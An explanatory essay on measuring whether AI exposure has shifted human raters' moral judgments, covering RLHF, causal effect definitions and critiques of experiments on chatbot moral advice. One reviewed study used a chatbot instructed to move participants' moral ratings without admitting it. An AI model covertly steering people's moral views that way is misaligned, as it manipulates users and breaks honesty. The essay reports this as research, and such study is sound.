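# How to tell whether AI exposure changed raters' moral judgments

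## What raters do, and what it would mean for AI to have changed their judgments

Raters, also called annotators, are people whom AI developers pay to judge text or situations. The developers use these judgments to train or test AI models. Some of the work is factual, such as checking whether an answer contains an error. Much of it is moral, such as deciding which of two replies treats a grieving user better, whether a joke demeans anybody, or whether a chatbot should have helped with a request at all. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, many raters have started using AI themselves. When their moral judgments shift, a developer needs to know whether AI caused the shift or the raters would have changed their minds anyway.

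Companies collect these judgments in several forms. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic lists its paid workers' jobs as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (the passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, an online record of platform policies). OpenAI has asked about values more directly. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out intended behavior, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. In a related OpenAI exercise, participants ranked model answers to value-laden prompts, then scored six criteria an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

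### From judgments to training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides into three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on example prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices so that it can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much. The reward model then scores answers that no person has read, in place of the raters.

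A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links choices to scores. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a rival $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices assumes that people prefer one answer to another with some fixed probability, and that disagreement is noise around it. Collecting more labels averages out random noise, but not a shift that raters share. Suppose 60% of raters would have preferred the blunter of two answers, and some common influence has raised that to 65%. Hiring ten times as many raters under the same influence would only give a more precise estimate of the 65%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk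 propose stress as the common influence, as a hypothesis without new data, but the same arithmetic applies to AI exposure, meaning contact with AI-written moral content. They also point out a practical obstacle, which is that the datasets available for analysis hardly ever record what the rater had seen beforehand. These datasets typically hold the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a time stamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater.

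The common influence can also be an earlier model. For example, a developer might train a chatbot on judgments from 2024. Raters use it, absorb some of its outlook, and judge its successor's answers in 2026. Their approval partly reflects the 2024 training, but the developer counts it as fresh human opinion. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call this double-counting in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and model its effects over many rounds. In their model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight $\lambda_1$, each person gives the AI's opinion a weight $\lambda_2$, and nobody corrects for the AI's opinion already containing their own. Beliefs settle on the true value if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, but above 1 the group becomes confident in a false value. With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both weights are slightly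 above 0.1.

That result assumes there is a true value for the group to miss, and people dispute whether moral questions have one. The double-counting occurs whether or not they do. Qiu and colleagues also report drops in the diversity of real users' messages after new GPT releases. They note that forces outside the loop, such as fact-checking, counteract the loop, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

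### Three routes of exposure

AI can influence a rater's judgment through the rater's own chatbot use, through the rating task, or through other people and media. At home, a rater might ask a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a sister, or whether it would be wrong to report a colleague. The developer doesn't see these conversations, but earlier experiments have found that such conversations can change opinions.

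Exposure to AI inside the task is easier to see than exposure outside it, and may be greater. In RLHF, raters compare AI-written text, so a person who ranks model answers to moral questions reads a model's moral reasoning all day. The volume can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale for one company's human feedback platforms.

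Some tasks also show raters a suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators matched quotations from community conversations to a fixed list of themes. Without suggestions, majorities of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the main set of quotations. When annotators could see GPT-4's proposals, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI. Occurrences of one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

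The same experiment shows the feedback loop on a small scale. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against labels that its own suggestions had shaped. Agreement among annotators rose as well. All five agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time unaided and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. A developer who uses agreement as a check on quality would have read this as an improvement. Theme coding leaves room for interpretation but is not moral judgment, so the effect on moral judgments may differ in size. The effect also probably varies between people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found, on an objective task, that annotators who liked AI less were more likely to correct its wrong labels.

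AI can influence even a rater who has never used a chatbot, through columns drafted with AI or arguments a friend picked up from a chatbot. This influence can spread with little direct contact. In a network experiment cited in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), simple software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of participants, and cooperation rose across the whole network.

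The routes call for different remedies. A developer can log the AI text inside a task and even randomize it. The developer can also ask raters about their private use of AI, but they may not remember or may not want to tell. Usually no record exists of the AI influence that reached any one person through friends and media.

### With exposure, minus without

The effect of AI exposure on a rater is the judgment the rater gives with exposure minus the judgment the same rater would have given without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes this as

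$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

where $u$ is the person, $t$ the treatment (here, exposure) and $c$ the control. If a rater who uses chatbots scores a white lie at 6 out of 10 for acceptability, and would have scored it at 5 without them, the effect is one point. The missing 5 is the counterfactual. Nobody can ever observe it, because the same person cannot both have and not have the exposure, and Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

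Holland gives two ways around it, each requiring assumptions that no one can fully test. One is to assume that the thing under study would not have changed on its own. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of the cause, because lamps do not normally turn themselves on. Comparing a rater's answers from 2022 and 2026 relies on the same assumption, using the old answer in place of the missing one. That works only if the rater's judgment without AI would have been the same in 2026 as in 2022, which is what the developer is trying to find out. The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of each individual's. If chance decides who gets exposure, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect, though it does not show which raters changed.

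Holland also insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so "without AI" needs to be defined. It could mean that this rater goes without AI while the rest of society keeps using it, or that the whole world is without AI, and the two are easy to confuse.

Epidemiologists had to separate direct from indirect effects long ago, since a vaccine protects people who never received it. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* sets out the comparisons. The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same population. The indirect effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in that population and unvaccinated people in a population with no vaccine. The total effect is the difference between vaccinated people in the population with the vaccine and people in the population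 without it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* shows, using definitions from Hudgens and Halloran, that the total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect.

The scheme carries over to raters. Let $Y(1;\alpha)$ be the average judgment of raters who use AI in a society where a share $\alpha$ of people do, and $Y(0;\alpha)$ the judgment they would give there without using it. Then

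$$\underbrace{Y(1;\alpha) - Y(0;0)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(1;\alpha) - Y(0;\alpha)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{Y(0;\alpha) - Y(0;0)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Suppose raters who use AI give a rating of 60 on a 100-point scale. The same raters would give 57 if they abstained while people around them kept using AI, and 50 in a world without AI. Telling raters to stay off chatbots would undo 3 points of AI's 10-point effect. A study that compared users with abstainers would detect those 3 points and miss the other 7.

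The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to screen raters for chatbot use needs the direct effect. A developer who wants to know how much of the "human opinion" in a dataset comes from earlier models needs the total effect, which is much harder to estimate because no experimenter can assign a whole society to go without AI. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference (2025)*, a review of the statistics, covers the extreme comparison, between everyone being exposed and no one being exposed, which it calls the global average treatment effect.

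### Six parts of an observed shift

A developer sees only a change in an average, which is cruder than any of these quantities. Suppose the share of raters who find a certain lie acceptable has risen from 40% to 52%. The table splits that rise into six parts, again with invented numbers.

| Part of the shift | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Lenient people join the pool or strict ones leave it (a composition effect) | +4 |
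| How the question is asked | New wording or a new order draws different answers | +3 |
| Delegation | Raters submit an AI's answer in place of their own judgment | +2 |
| Random variation | Answers wobble from one occasion to the next | −1 |
| Organic change | Raters change their minds as they would have without AI | +6 |
| Change of mind caused by AI | Exposure moves raters' own judgments | −2 |
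| Observed shift | | +12 |

In this example, AI made raters slightly stricter even though the average grew more lenient. No one could tell this from the 12 points alone. In real data, the parts will not simply add up, because they interact. For example, a new wording may affect new raters more than experienced ones.

The effect of question wording deserves more attention than it usually gets. Kanwal and Tran review decades of studies, some of which found that people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates. In other studies, people gave different preferences depending on whether the researcher asked them to choose, rate or set a price. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking a question helps form the answer.

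In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A different answer next month is therefore weak evidence that someone has changed their mind, though this doesn't mean the original choices were random. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, while the standard accuracy measure barely changed. A developer who watched only that measure could miss a large change in the labels.

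Among the many sources of organic change, Kanwal and Tran list differences between generations, the passage from one stage of life to the next, circumstances such as scarcity, and the act of choosing. The last is especially relevant to raters. After choosing, people come to like what they picked more and what they rejected less, mostly when they had no firm view already. The preferences of someone who makes hundreds of such choices a week may therefore drift through the work itself, even without exposure to AI.

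Whether AI changed the labels is a broader question than whether it changed the raters' minds. Raters can delegate judgments to AI without changing their own views, and AI may also affect who is in the pool if the work drives some people away. A change in labels can be hard to classify. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators accepted many of GPT-4's suggestions, but they worked no faster with them and failed the comprehension checks no more often, which suggests they weren't just clicking through. Finding out whether they had come to see the quotations differently would take a further test, such as giving them similar quotations later without suggestions.

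### Estimating the missing path

Researchers on recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, have tried to measure influence against a baseline of organic change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) treats a person's preferences as hidden and changing over time. A platform records only the menus it offered and what the person picked. The researchers assume that the better an item suits someone, the likelier they are to pick it, and they train a neural network to infer from past menus and picks what the person's preferences are likely to be at the next step. They can then simulate that person under a recommender the person has never used, by drawing a menu, drawing a pick, adding both to the history and repeating.

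Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use as their baseline a person who had access to all content and could take it all in. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that chooses at random and call the resulting changes in preferences "natural preference shifts". An appendix considers people a platform has already influenced, as is true of many raters today. One network estimates a person's initial preferences from their later choices. To "turn back time", as the paper puts it, a second network predicts how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

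The method could run on real histories, but the tests used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The simulated users' preferences followed rules that the researchers had written, so the researchers could look up what a user preferred at any step. They could also run users drawn from the same starting point through another recommender and observe the results.

The recommender trained for long-run engagement pulled users into one region of preference space, while users of the random recommender stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by how much less a user's picks would be worth under the baseline preferences. Calculated from their published scores, that gap is 7.57 against the starting preferences and 8.58 against the natural path under the random recommender, so a before-and-after comparison would have understated the influence.

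The estimates also contained an error that the researchers could detect only because they knew the true values. Judged by users' natural preferences, the choices this recommender led them to make were worth −1.09, but the learned model estimated +2.05. The model still ranked the recommender below one that the researchers had penalized for shifting preferences, which was what they needed. A developer who wants to know how far AI has moved raters needs the size of the change, and with real raters would have had no true value to check the +2.05 against.

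This method is hard to apply to raters for two more reasons. Different sets of preferences can produce the same choices, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, so the inferred preferences depend heavily on the assumed choice rule. The baseline also has no obvious counterpart for raters, because a chatbot that gave moral advice at random would be an odd substitute for having no chatbot.

### When AI holds judgments in place

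The discussion so far has mostly pictured AI as a push. It could also be a brake. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people whose personal assistants learn their values from past behavior. Social conditions drift at speed $v$, and people adapt to them at rate $w$. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values, updates it at rate $\lambda$, and pulls the user toward it with strength $\alpha$. Once things settle, the user trails behind conditions by

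$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without the assistant's pull, the lag is $v/w$. At the paper's default settings, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. Simulated populations also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the pull was stronger.

In this version of the model, people's values eventually change at the same speed with or without the assistant, but later with it, so an analyst who looked only at the slope of a trend would miss the assistant's effect. When Tomašev and colleagues let social conditions respond to what people currently value, the slope also falls, which they call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as fast as people adapt to institutions, then under their formula society changes at half the outside rate without the assistants' pull and at a third of the outside rate with the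 default pull.

These are equations and simulations with no human data, and the backward pull is an assumption rather than a finding. Still, a general chatbot could plausibly exert such a pull on raters, because it learned from judgments that people gave some years earlier. If raters would have moved five points on some question and AI held them back by five, the developer would see a flat line, which could also mean that AI had no effect. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of where raters would have gone without AI.

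### Cause and legitimacy

A rater who changes an answer because of AI has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose someone sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive, a chatbot lays out the evidence that lobsters feel pain, and the person checks the evidence and changes their mind. This is a real effect by Holland's definition, but most people would call it learning if the argument had come from a friend or a book. Another rater might give way to the same chatbot because it flattered them. The difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$ could be identical for both raters, since it measures how far a judgment moved and not whether the reasons were good.

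Kanwal and Tran go further and point out that societies shape values on purpose. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less. They ask that the values resulting from AI influence stay coherent, rest on sound information, and be ones people endorse on reflection, and that the process neither manipulate people nor leave them less able to direct their own lives. They also scrutinize organic change, since preferences formed under inequality or misinformation can be as suspect as any that a chatbot produces. Carroll and colleagues similarly treat a departure from their natural baseline as a reason to look more closely, and accept that some departures will be harmless.

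Double-counting is a problem even when the chatbot persuades raters with good arguments. The rater it persuaded about lobsters may well hold a better view than before. But if the developer cites that rater's agreement as evidence that the chatbot was right about the ethics, the developer counts the chatbot's argument twice.

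## Experiments that expose people to AI moral advice

Since ChatGPT appeared, several teams have randomly assigned people to receive different AI advice on moral questions and then compared the groups' answers. Whether the groups remain comparable depends on who drops out, whom the researchers exclude, and what the comparison group does during the study. Each of these has caused problems in at least one experiment.

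### The trolley problem, three weeks after ChatGPT's release

In an early experiment, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the original ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers on each side, and on 21 December 2022 they showed one of the six to each participant. All participants were US residents.

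Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that their advice came from ChatGPT, while others read the same advice attributed to a "moral advisor".

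In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of people whom ChatGPT had advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those it had advised against it. When the advice was attributed to a human, the figures were 72% and 17%. When asked what they would have said without any advice, 80% of people gave the same answer as before, and these hypothetical answers still differed according to the advice they had read. A developer who asks raters whether AI has influenced them may get equally unreliable answers.

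These percentages leave out most participants. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people, who made a moral judgment and then answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and which way it went. The analysis included only the 767 people (41%) who got both right. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, so they didn't choose the exclusions to suit the results. But because the checks came after the advice, the advice could have affected who passed, and random assignment no longer ensures that the groups analyzed are comparable.

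Suppose, for example, that the advice has no effect, and 40% of people approve of the push no matter what they read. Half of the participants read carefully and remember the advice. The other half skim, and when asked what the advice was, they assume it matched their own judgment.

For example, 100 people might be advised to push, of whom 40 approve of pushing and 60 disapprove. All 50 careful readers pass the check, including 20 who approve. The 50 skimmers guess that the advice matched their own view, so the 20 who approve stay in and the 30 who disapprove drop out. That leaves 70 people, 40 of whom (57%) approve. If another 100 people with the same views are advised not to push, the check instead removes the 20 skimmers who approve, leaving 80 people, 20 of whom (25%) approve. The researchers would find a 32-point effect even though the advice changed no one's judgment.

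There is no evidence that the real participants guessed like this, but it is safer to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they noticed the advice. This usually gives a smaller estimated effect because it includes people who ignored the text. Raters skim too, so this estimate is also closer to what a developer wants to know. Alternatively, researchers can test attention before showing the advice.

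A follow-up in Japan makes the bridge result look less secure. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, randomly assigned 1,814 people to different tasks, advisors and directions of advice, and analyzed all of them. In a comparison group of 111 people from an earlier survey, who had answered without advice, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% approved of the push from the bridge. Advice shifted answers about the switch toward what it recommended, but it had no detectable effect on answers about the bridge, where the American study had found a strong effect.

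Ikeda suggests that logical advice does little against the horror of pushing someone to their death, perhaps especially in Japan. The American exclusions might also explain the result, as might the advice itself, which GPT-4 had newly written. Ikeda's comparison is weakened because the group without advice answered about three weeks earlier, did several tasks in one sitting, and was not randomly assigned as part of the same experiment. But Krügel and colleagues had no advice-free group, so they could show that the two kinds of advice led to different answers but not which kind had changed people's answers.

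### Reasons, or a bare recommendation

If chatbots change minds by arguing well, advice with reasons should change more minds than advice without them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this on the bridge problem in May 2023, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They reused one earlier answer from each side and, for some participants, deleted the sentences that gave the argument. The table covers the 1,269 participants who passed the same two checks as before and shows the share who thought it right to push.

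| Named advisor | Reasons included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The reasons made no detectable difference, although people rated the reasoned advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues infer that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out and justify their choice afterward. The published version, *Justification optional*, presents this only as something advice "might" do. The exclusions could also help explain why the four rows look alike. If part of the gap between the columns came from people guessing that the advice had agreed with them, that part would appear in every row.

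*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with few exclusions and more ordinary questions. In one of its dilemmas, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the altruistic one. In the first of three experiments, 189 British participants used a 100-point slider to mark what should be done. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

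The second experiment, with 490 people, recorded answers before and after the advice. Participants first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. For example, the useless version told someone with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated it far below the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, and the researchers found no difference between the versions in how persuasive that advice was.

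In the third experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues kept the helpful chatbot and varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. One group read good reasons. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and its answers moved about 7 points in the selfish direction. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than the restatement. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. Its answers moved about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, and stop when something is obviously wrong with it.

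This design is good for finding out why advice works but poor for measuring its general effect. AI-attributed advice had a detectable effect in three of the first experiment's six dilemmas, and the later experiments used two of those three. The third experiment also dropped the altruistic advice, which had moved people less, so 7 points isn't an estimate for a typical moral question. The researchers took their last measurement right after the advice, and they suspect that the effect may be short-lived.

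These results suggest that a label proposed by an AI could influence raters as much as a page of argument, which fits the earlier finding that annotators adopted many of GPT-4's proposed themes. The results also bear on later judgments, because a rater who accepted a good argument can apply it to the next case, while one who merely deferred has no particular reason to give the same answer once the advice is gone.

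### Talking to a chatbot with principles

To see whether a shift outlasts the conversation, researchers have to ask again later without the chatbot. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did this with two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). Participants answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before answering again. Two weeks after that, they answered all 20 alone again. The 124 people in the analysis had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or about 49 each.

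A person may accept harm for the sake of a better outcome because they care a great deal about outcomes or because harming people doesn't bother them much. Counting such answers doesn't show how much each reason contributed. Process dissociation, a method that began in memory research, separates the two. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that the method compares situations where two mental processes favor the same response with situations where they conflict.

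In one dilemma from *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, townspeople are hiding from soldiers, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the "incongruent" version, smothering the baby would save the townspeople's lives, so concern for outcomes favors smothering it, while aversion to harm favors refusing. In the "congruent" version, smothering the baby would only save them from forced labor, so both inclinations favor refusing.

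The model supposes that a concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability $U$. If it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm settles it with probability $D$, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting harm are then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D,$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $U$, and the second line then gives $D$:

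$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}),$$

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}.$$

Suppose two people each reject harm in 5 of 10 incongruent dilemmas, so a simple count gives them the same score. The first rejects it in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas, which gives $U = 0.4$ and $D = 0.83$. The second rejects it in only 6 of 10, which gives $U = 0.1$ and $D = 0.56$. The first person cares more about outcomes and is more averse to causing harm. If someone's answers follow outcomes perfectly, $U$ is 1 and the formula for $D$ divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person in this study and four in their next study.

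The names of the two inclinations are more philosophical than the method justifies. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling them tendencies to maximize outcomes and to reject harm, because an answer can agree with a principle without being based on it. For example, someone might spare the baby because they doubt that the soldiers would find the hiding place.

The average scores in the first study were as follows. They are on a standardized scale, so a negative number means below average.

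| Inclination | Chatbot argued from | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based ($D$) | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based ($D$) | Consequences | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based ($U$) | Rules | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based ($U$) | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Users moved toward their chatbot's principle and stayed about where they were on the other. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by $d = 0.90$ in rule-based inclination and $d = 0.98$ in outcome-based inclination, which are large differences. Two weeks later, the first gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a slight decay, though two weeks is a short time for gaps to shrink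 that much.

They also attribute the persistence to people internalizing the chatbots' arguments, which may be partly right. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered what they had decided after discussing them. New dilemmas in the final wave would have helped to show whether people's outlook had changed or they were only remembering their answers.

This first study had no group without a chatbot. Holland's point that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative applies here, because the alternative to one chatbot was the other. The study gives good evidence that people who talked to the rule-based chatbot ended up with different judgments from those who talked to the other one, but it doesn't show how far either group had moved from where it would have been without AI. Discussing 20 dilemmas at length, or just answering them a second time,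 could change people's judgments by itself. The flat rows in the table suggest that repetition had little effect, but only if neither chatbot affected the inclination it wasn't promoting.

Dropout also adds some uncertainty, since 34 of the 160 people Lyu and colleagues recruited didn't complete all three waves. If the people who left were those annoyed by one chatbot, the people who remained would look more persuadable than the original group. The exclusions in the trolley experiment raise the same problem on a larger scale.

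The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, users of the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on outcome-based inclination ($d = 0.67$) and about the same on rule-based inclination. Users of the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rule-based inclination ($d = 0.77$) and lower on outcome-based inclination ($d = -0.75$). This drop shows that a chatbot could affect the inclination it wasn't promoting, so the flat rows in the first study were an unreliable substitute for a control group. The second study's control group had neither a discussion nor an AI, so some of the difference could come from discussing the dilemmas.

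Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, the death penalty, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues estimated each chatbot's indirect effect on policy views, meaning the change that came through the inclination it had strengthened. The rule-based chatbot's estimated indirect effect was negative for agreement with 10 of the policies and for willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect, on abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect.

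The policies range across the political spectrum, so the pattern looks like a reluctance to approve anything new, which the researchers had predicted. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the dilemmas. The experiment randomly assigned people to chatbots, but a strong rule-based inclination was not randomly assigned, and people who have one may oppose new policies for other reasons. The estimates are also not simple differences in support between the groups, and some only just differ from zero. For voting on compulsory military service, the upper end of the interval was −0.001.

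If the finding holds up, it should worry developers. Talking to a chatbot about runaway trolleys could change how a rater judges an answer about vaccination, and developers who tracked only raters' conversations with AI about vaccination would miss the cause.

### High ratings down, low ratings up

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes after much shorter conversations. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the misdeed again. For four misdeeds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to shift the rating without admitting it. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as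 whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven people rated all eight again about two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Among the 26 people who had cases in both directions and returned for the follow-up, the average rating in cases where the chatbot argued for strictness rose from 3.19 to 4.44 just afterward and 4.67 two weeks later. In cases where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then 6.97. The average control rating barely changed, at 5.40, 5.40 and 5.37.

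High first answers tend to fall when people answer again, and low ones tend to rise, even if nobody argues with the people who gave them. This is regression to the mean. An answer reflects a person's settled view plus some chance variation, such as mood or a hasty reading. Chance pushed up many of the high answers and is unlikely to push up the same ones again.

Suppose three people's settled view of a misdeed is 4 and another three people's is 6. On any occasion, each person may answer 2 points below their settled view, exactly at it, or 2 points above. A typical first round gives

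- 2, 4 and 6 from the people whose settled view is 4
- 4, 6 and 8 from the people whose settled view is 6.

The three answers above 5 are 6, 6 and 8, which average 6.67. The people who gave them have settled views of 4, 6 and 6, so their next answers should average 5.33. The three answers below 5 average 3.33 and should rise to 4.67. Both averages would move by 1.33 points without anyone changing their mind. If a chatbot had argued for lower ratings with the first group and higher ratings with the second, both shifts would be mistaken for its effect.

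The average of all six answers is 5 in both rounds. For the same reason, the flat control line in the main analysis is not reassuring. The control ratings mixed high and low first answers, so their average started near the middle and had little room to regress. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same flaw. For the persuasive chatbot, it counts both a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one as successes, but for the control conversations, falls and rises cancel out.

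Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean in a supplementary analysis that split the control ratings into those above and below 5. The ratings that the chatbot had argued about changed over the five-minute conversation, while control ratings on the same side of 5 did not. The differences were statistically significant in both directions ($p = 0.045$ for leniency and $p = 0.008$ for strictness). Regression to the mean therefore does not explain the immediate effect, although the sample is small and the p-value for leniency is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

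The two-week result is less clear. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion. But if the persuaded ratings fell early and the control ratings fell later, the gap between them had narrowed by the end, and some of the chatbot's apparent effect may have been a fall that would have happened anyway. The supplementary check doesn't compare equally extreme persuaded and control ratings from the first rating to the last, which would settle the matter. Among the low ratings, the control ratings also drifted upward, and the difference between the two sets was not significant. Regression could also explain why the effects seemed to grow over the two weeks.

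Another problem is that the control conversations didn't cover the misdeeds. Thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes may moderate someone's view even without persuasion, but talking about cats won't. A chatbot that discussed the same misdeeds evenhandedly would have been a better comparison. It would have been better still to randomize the direction of persuasion for every conversation, so that the chatbot sometimes argued for raising ratings that were already high. Lyu and colleagues' design has this advantage, since participants' first answers didn't affect which chatbot they got.

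Besides immorality, participants rated how much punishment each person deserved. The overall effect on these ratings was small at first and undetectable two weeks later. A developer who checks for AI influence with only one moral question may therefore miss its effect on answers to a closely related one.

### When the advice reverses

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an advisor in a simulated command center. The advisor was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterward, the cadets chose among five options in a hypothetical war. The options ranged from 6 million deaths, with all the soldiers dying and all the civilians surviving, to 4 million deaths, with all the civilians dying and all the soldiers surviving.

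The cadets first answered alone. Their advisor then recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. This included 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, nearly the same proportion. Next, the same advisor recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

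Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with advice for a while. Some cadets described it that way, writing that their final choice had been their original answer. But the cadets had leaned toward protecting civilians from the start, so returning to their own view would have moved them in the same direction as obeying the second recommendation. All the cadets received the recommendations in the same order, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. About a third of the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had begun, and only one finished less so. Reasserting their values would only have returned them to their starting point, so the second recommendation probably contributed to the shift.

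A third group that received the first recommendation and then answered again without a second would have shown whether the first effect fades on its own. The study also doesn't measure the effect of long exposure to moral advice, because the advisors had spent the three months of teamwork on intelligence and targeting tasks. It does show that a shift can easily disappear when the next message points the other way. A developer who tests raters soon after they have used a chatbot might find an effect that a conversation with a colleague would undo.

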